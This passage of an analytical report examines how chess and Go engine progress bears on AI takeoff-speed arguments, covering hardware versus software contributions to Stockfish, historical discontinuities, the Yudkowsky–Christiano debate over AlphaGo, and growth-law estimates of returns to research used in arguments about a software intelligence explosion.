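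The total is then 568 points, and a third of it comes from hardware. With the 631 points from Stockfish's own tests, which were also played on equal terms, the total is 820 and hardware's share is 23 percent. Hippke's range of 30 to 50 percent should therefore be roughly 23 to 33 percent. In an earlier comment on Christiano's post, he added the two contributions and roughly estimated software's share at 70 percent. Both totals assume that eight times the compute would add as many points to Stockfish 13 as it did to Stockfish 3. If the newer engine gains less, hardware's share is lower.

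The results of the same experiment are simpler to compare in doublings. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so hardware accounted for 37.5 percent of the eight doublings. Software's contribution doubled about every 1.6 years, and affordable hardware's about every 2.7.

The Elo figures are also inconsistent. Stockfish 3 gained an average of 63 points from each of three doublings. If later doublings added no more than that, five would add at most 315 points, yet five were enough to match an engine supposedly 379 or 631 points stronger. The result expressed in doublings avoids this problem because it doesn't use the rating lists.

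### Why the same gap is 379 points or 631

Stockfish's developers measure progress by playing new versions against old ones, while CCRL plays each version against many different engines. Hippke concluded that self-testing inflates the scores. A likely reason is that two versions of Stockfish judge most positions the same way, so the newer one keeps exploiting the same few weaknesses in the older one. Other engines have different weaknesses, and a change that helps beat the old Stockfish may help little against them.

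The choice of openings can also affect ratings. A contributor to the thread *The Stockfish ELO problem* says that CCRL and CEGT start games from normal openings, and that lists using unusual ones show a different pattern among the top engines. The 379 points are therefore a better guide to how much Stockfish improved against the field, though draws may compress that figure.

### What the tests leave out

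Hippke compared old and new versions of Stockfish in games of 30 seconds or less. He expected the result to hold in longer games but did not test it. Both engines search more positions in a longer game, so the older one might need a larger or smaller multiple of the newer one's computing power to match it.

His two experiments also used different engines and covered different periods, so they do not measure adaptation in the way Christiano intended. Stockfish recently improved 32-fold in eight years, a pace that would produce a several-thousandfold improvement in two decades. Stockfish 8's advantage on slow machines was only 100-fold to 1,000-fold over roughly that time. Adaptation would produce a difference in this direction, but so would unusually fast recent progress in Stockfish.

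Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a neural network, so the factor of 32 includes the 2020 jump. Christiano wanted to use a version from before the network, because Stockfish's developers trained the network with computing power that programmers in 2013 did not have. Hippke's test counts only the compute an engine uses while playing, so all the gains from training the network count as software progress.

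This problem is much bigger in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, an open-source Go program, is ranked 5 dan on one server while running on a single processor core with one playout per move. Older programs cannot reach that rank even on large computing clusters, so KataGo's compute-equivalent gain over them would have no finite value. The commenter credited most of KataGo's strength to hardware that made large networks practical, since the underlying algorithms were comparatively old. Christiano replied that progress in other kinds of software might still be informative about neural networks.

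Large computers also help programmers write better software for small ones. In *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion from November 2025, John Kominek noted that Stockfish's team develops the engine on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run it on laptops and phones. He argued that developers who had only phones could not have produced today's Stockfish.

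## How chess and Go are used in arguments about takeoff speed

Chess and Go come up in two separate arguments about takeoff speed. The first is about whether AI ability could jump so far above trend that nobody has time to prepare and the developer responsible leaves every rival behind. The second is about whether AI that improves its own software could keep accelerating on unchanged hardware. Either the jump or the feedback loop could happen without the other. A feedback loop made only of small steps can still become very fast. AlphaGo pulled far ahead of its rivals even though no Go program was doing research.

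### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts starts from the base rate for technologies of any kind, which seldom jump by more than ten years of progress. It then asks whether a jump is more likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. It found none of the arguments it reviewed persuasive, though it considers the question open. One argument is that developers could copy a finished AGI onto many machines at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can also spread quickly, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply assumes that slightly worse AI will already be in use, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

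*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) later gave the final count: ten events had each clearly advanced a trend by more than a hundred years of progress at its previous rate. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one jump of that size, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. Because AI Impacts had looked specifically for trends likely to contain jumps, these figures are also upper bounds.

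Grace describes chess as so smooth that a point four years above trend catches the eye. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The trends averaged one jump of a hundred years or more per thousand years, so the 34 years of chess data had only about a 3 percent chance of containing one. Even if AI were ten times as prone to such jumps as other technologies, chess would probably have had none. (The average includes some very long trends, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate is higher.)

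Grace counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Elo measures overall performance, so we would expect it to be among the smoother trends. Grace also noticed that in fourteen of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check, but if the pattern is real, a discontinuity is often the start of a faster trend, as it was for AlphaGo and its successors.

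### Yudkowsky and Christiano on AlphaGo

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world.

In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejected this step. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's ability, let alone 95 percent of its effect on the world. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which broke the trend in Go even though nearly everything in it already existed, including the matrix arithmetic and the specialized chips. Another was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.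 Yudkowsky granted that people can always find forerunners in hindsight, but argued that these wouldn't form a smooth curve on a graph of playing strength.

Christiano answered a few days later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. He argued that Go programs could improve so quickly because very few people had invested in them, which let a well-funded laboratory make gains that a busier field would have found years earlier. If he is right, jumps like AlphaGo's should become rarer as a technology attracts more money.

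Christiano then asked Yudkowsky to predict the graph of chess strength over time, and whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump in it. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's Alpha programs. He added that he had no strong opinion about the chess trend, and that DeepMind had been aiming more for generality there than for raw strength. Christiano made no prediction. The next day he posted SSDF's list, but he thought its last point reflected only the first version of neural evaluation, so he said he didn't know the impact either.

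Stockfish's jump in 2020 suggests that Yudkowsky's guess about neural networks was right in direction. But the jump equaled at most five years of earlier progress, which is small enough to fit Christiano's view too. Neither man had committed to a size for the jump, so the chess record can't show which of them was right.

The same conversation turned to financial markets, where prices were swinging over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese company. Yudkowsky had read about the company weeks before, and he thought traders were reacting late despite their strong incentive to act early. He therefore saw no reason to trust that farsighted investors would make AI's economic effects arrive early and smoothly. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5 percent over the latest few days, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2 percent move was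 close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande.

Christiano's estimate of how far DeepMind was ahead of the trend in Go roughly doubled during his discussion with Yudkowsky. He began with the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which he estimated was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, with one of those stones due to more compute. That is close to the old trend of one stone a year. After including later versions, he estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead. Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit because somebody could have chosen them in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and recalculated in Elo. The strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year, which put it 11 years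 ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for ratings inflated by self-play, which left seven to nine. His final best guess was ten years, which he agreed was much more than five.

He also conceded that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero had improved at Go, takeoff would be extremely fast. Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about which past technologies AGI will resemble. Christiano thinks that inventions start small and matter little until an industry grows up around them, and that industries improve fairly steadily. Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' Flyer and argued that the Flyer's prototypes were not just slower versions of the same machine. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. Ratings can show how far ahead of trend a program was, but not whether AGI will behave more like an invention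 or an industry.

How abrupt AlphaGo's success seems also depends on how good one thinks earlier programs were. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. These milestones leave out several years in which programs were already strong. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, which is better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and some Go players recall serious amateurs training against it. Yudkowsky doubted the 5-dan claims and wondered whether they depended on narrow conditions, such as particular time limits. Zen earned its rank on the KGS server through many games against people, which partly answers his doubt, though its owners could choose the hardware.

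### The growth law

AI Impacts' reply to the feedback argument is that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate. It added that a quantitative model of the loop could change its mind. Erdil and colleagues use one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

For software, A is efficiency, measured as the compute-equivalent gain over some starting version. I is the research input at a given time, such as the number of researchers or experiments, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate from the same research input. The exponent λ describes how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, doubling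 the input raises the growth rate by only 41 percent.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If research input I and efficiency A both grow at steady rates, A^(−β) × I^λ must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. Efficiency therefore doubles r times each time research input doubles. Cumulative input grows at the same rate as current input in this case, so efficiency also doubles r times each time cumulative input doubles.

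Now suppose AI systems do the research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The law becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The equation then gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, so it must stop applying before that date. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

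### Fitting the law to Stockfish

Stockfish is one of the few programs with enough data to estimate β and λ separately. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. They measured efficiency by converting Elo gains with a formula based on Stockfish's own measurements, in which a gain of E points multiplies efficiency by e^(E/143), so a doubling of efficiency is worth 99 points.

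The estimates are 0.476 for β and 0.392 for λ, which make r about 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only a little more than one standard error away, so the data can't rule out that r is above it. If a program with these exponents did its own research, the loop would fade slowly, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 6 percent longer than the last. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, efficiency would still be growing at 56 percent of its original rate.

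A simpler method, dividing Stockfish's 55 percent annual growth in efficiency by the 23 percent annual growth in the number of tests, gives a very different r of 2.4. But this method is only reliable if efficiency and the number of tests have both settled into steady growth, or if λ is fairly large. Otherwise, some of the progress it attributes to growth in testing can be progress that a constant level of testing would also have produced.

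Converting Elo to efficiency adds uncertainty that the standard error leaves out. The estimate of r is inversely proportional to the Elo points assumed per doubling, so assuming 80 points instead of 99 would raise it to just above 1. Hippke's experiment suggests a lower r. In Stockfish's own tests, version 13 scored 631 points higher than version 3, which the formula converts to an 82-fold gain in efficiency. Hippke measured a 32-fold gain, and rescaling to match it would lower r to about 0.65.

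Fishtest's count is also a doubtful measure of research. It is a count of experiments, so it is weak evidence of how many people had ideas or how good the ideas were, and it omits progress borrowed from other fields. Developers may also run more tests when progress already looks promising, which would make testing partly a result of progress. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. They found statistically significant evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but thought further controls or a different model might overturn it.

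### From Stockfish to AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought put such estimates at the center of the feedback argument. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research while hardware stays constant. Their argument needs no sudden jumps, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research. They cite the estimates of r that Erdil and colleagues made for five fields:

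| Field | Estimate of r | 90 percent range | Growth rates simply divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.51 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |

This report calculates the range for chess from its standard error. Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, and Eth and Davidson give it less weight than computer vision. One of their reasons is that the chess algorithms don't use deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI. That is not quite right, because Stockfish has used a small neural network since 2020 and the data include the resulting jump. But image classifiers are much more like language models than chess engines are.

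However, the chess estimate rests on the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, but only a single average rate of improvement for each of the other four fields, so those estimates mostly stay close to the simple ratio of growth rates. In chess, the detailed data led to an estimate two-thirds lower than that ratio. A one-third reduction would bring the computer vision estimate to about 1. Nobody knows whether better data would lower the other estimates, but the chess result gives some reason to suspect they are too high.

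Eth and Davidson think r is higher for AI than computer vision suggests. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and prompting, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They expect r to fall eventually, since software on fixed hardware must have some limit, but see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it produces more than ten. The follow-up is not independent evidence about r, since both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by a group that includes Besiroglu, a coauthor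 of the Stockfish study.

Eth and Davidson take most seriously the objection that past software progress took place while compute was growing fast. Researchers use compute to run experiments, so if hardware stopped improving, much of the software progress might stop too. They reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, that AI researchers could design better experiments, and that small experiments can be used to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

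Chess provides more direct evidence about this objection than about the size of r. Because Fishtest counts experiments, the fitted λ measures how much faster progress becomes when developers run more of them at once. At 0.392, ten times as many tests make progress about 2.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it about six times as fast. If AI research is similar, a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress much less than in proportion to their number, and less still if they had to share a fixed supply of compute. Whether the feedback could sustain itself is still under study. A July 2026 piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discusses a new economic model of this question.

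Several features of chess make it hard to extend any of these numbers to AI research. An engine has one task and an exact score, so developers can find out whether a change helped by having the engine play enough games. Training a new AI system can take months, and researchers disagree about which abilities to measure. Chess and Go programs also came from small teams, which is why a single well-funded project could move so far ahead in Go. Quick experiments and a clear score should make chess progress unusually fast, but chess also has a ceiling on playing strength, and an engine can't make up for diminishing returns by learning to do something new.

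The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research than chess or Go, and it also has a clear score. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026) values it because many people have contributed over time, which gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took. By April 2026, the record listed four recent contributions as the work of AI agents. The speedrun is still a small and cheap task, so it shares some of the weaknesses of chess as a guide to research on the largest models.

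### A recent break in the language-model trend

In November 2026 OpenAI published a progress record for language models, a little like a rating list. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. METR analyzed the data for 13 OpenAI models, all scored on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

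The new rate is seven times the old one, so six months at the new rate bring as much progress as three and a half years at the old rate. If the new rate lasted about 20 months, models would be ten years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts' method might still not find a ten-year discontinuity, because the lead would build up over several models, as it did with AlphaGo and its successors.

Part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the break is mostly catching up, and the steep rate shouldn't last. The philosopher Toby Ord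 has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the text sample was small.

Loss also misses a large part of progress because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, when OpenAI's loss was still nearly flat. So the timing of the acceleration depends on the measure, as it does in chess.

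The break shows that progress on a heavily funded technology can change pace abruptly, which counts somewhat against the idea that large industries always improve smoothly. It is much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A graph of loss against time combines the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs, just as SSDF's 2008 list combined the effects of a new engine and a new computer. Separating the two would require knowing how much compute went into each model, and testing for feedback would also require knowing how much of the research behind each model was done by AI.
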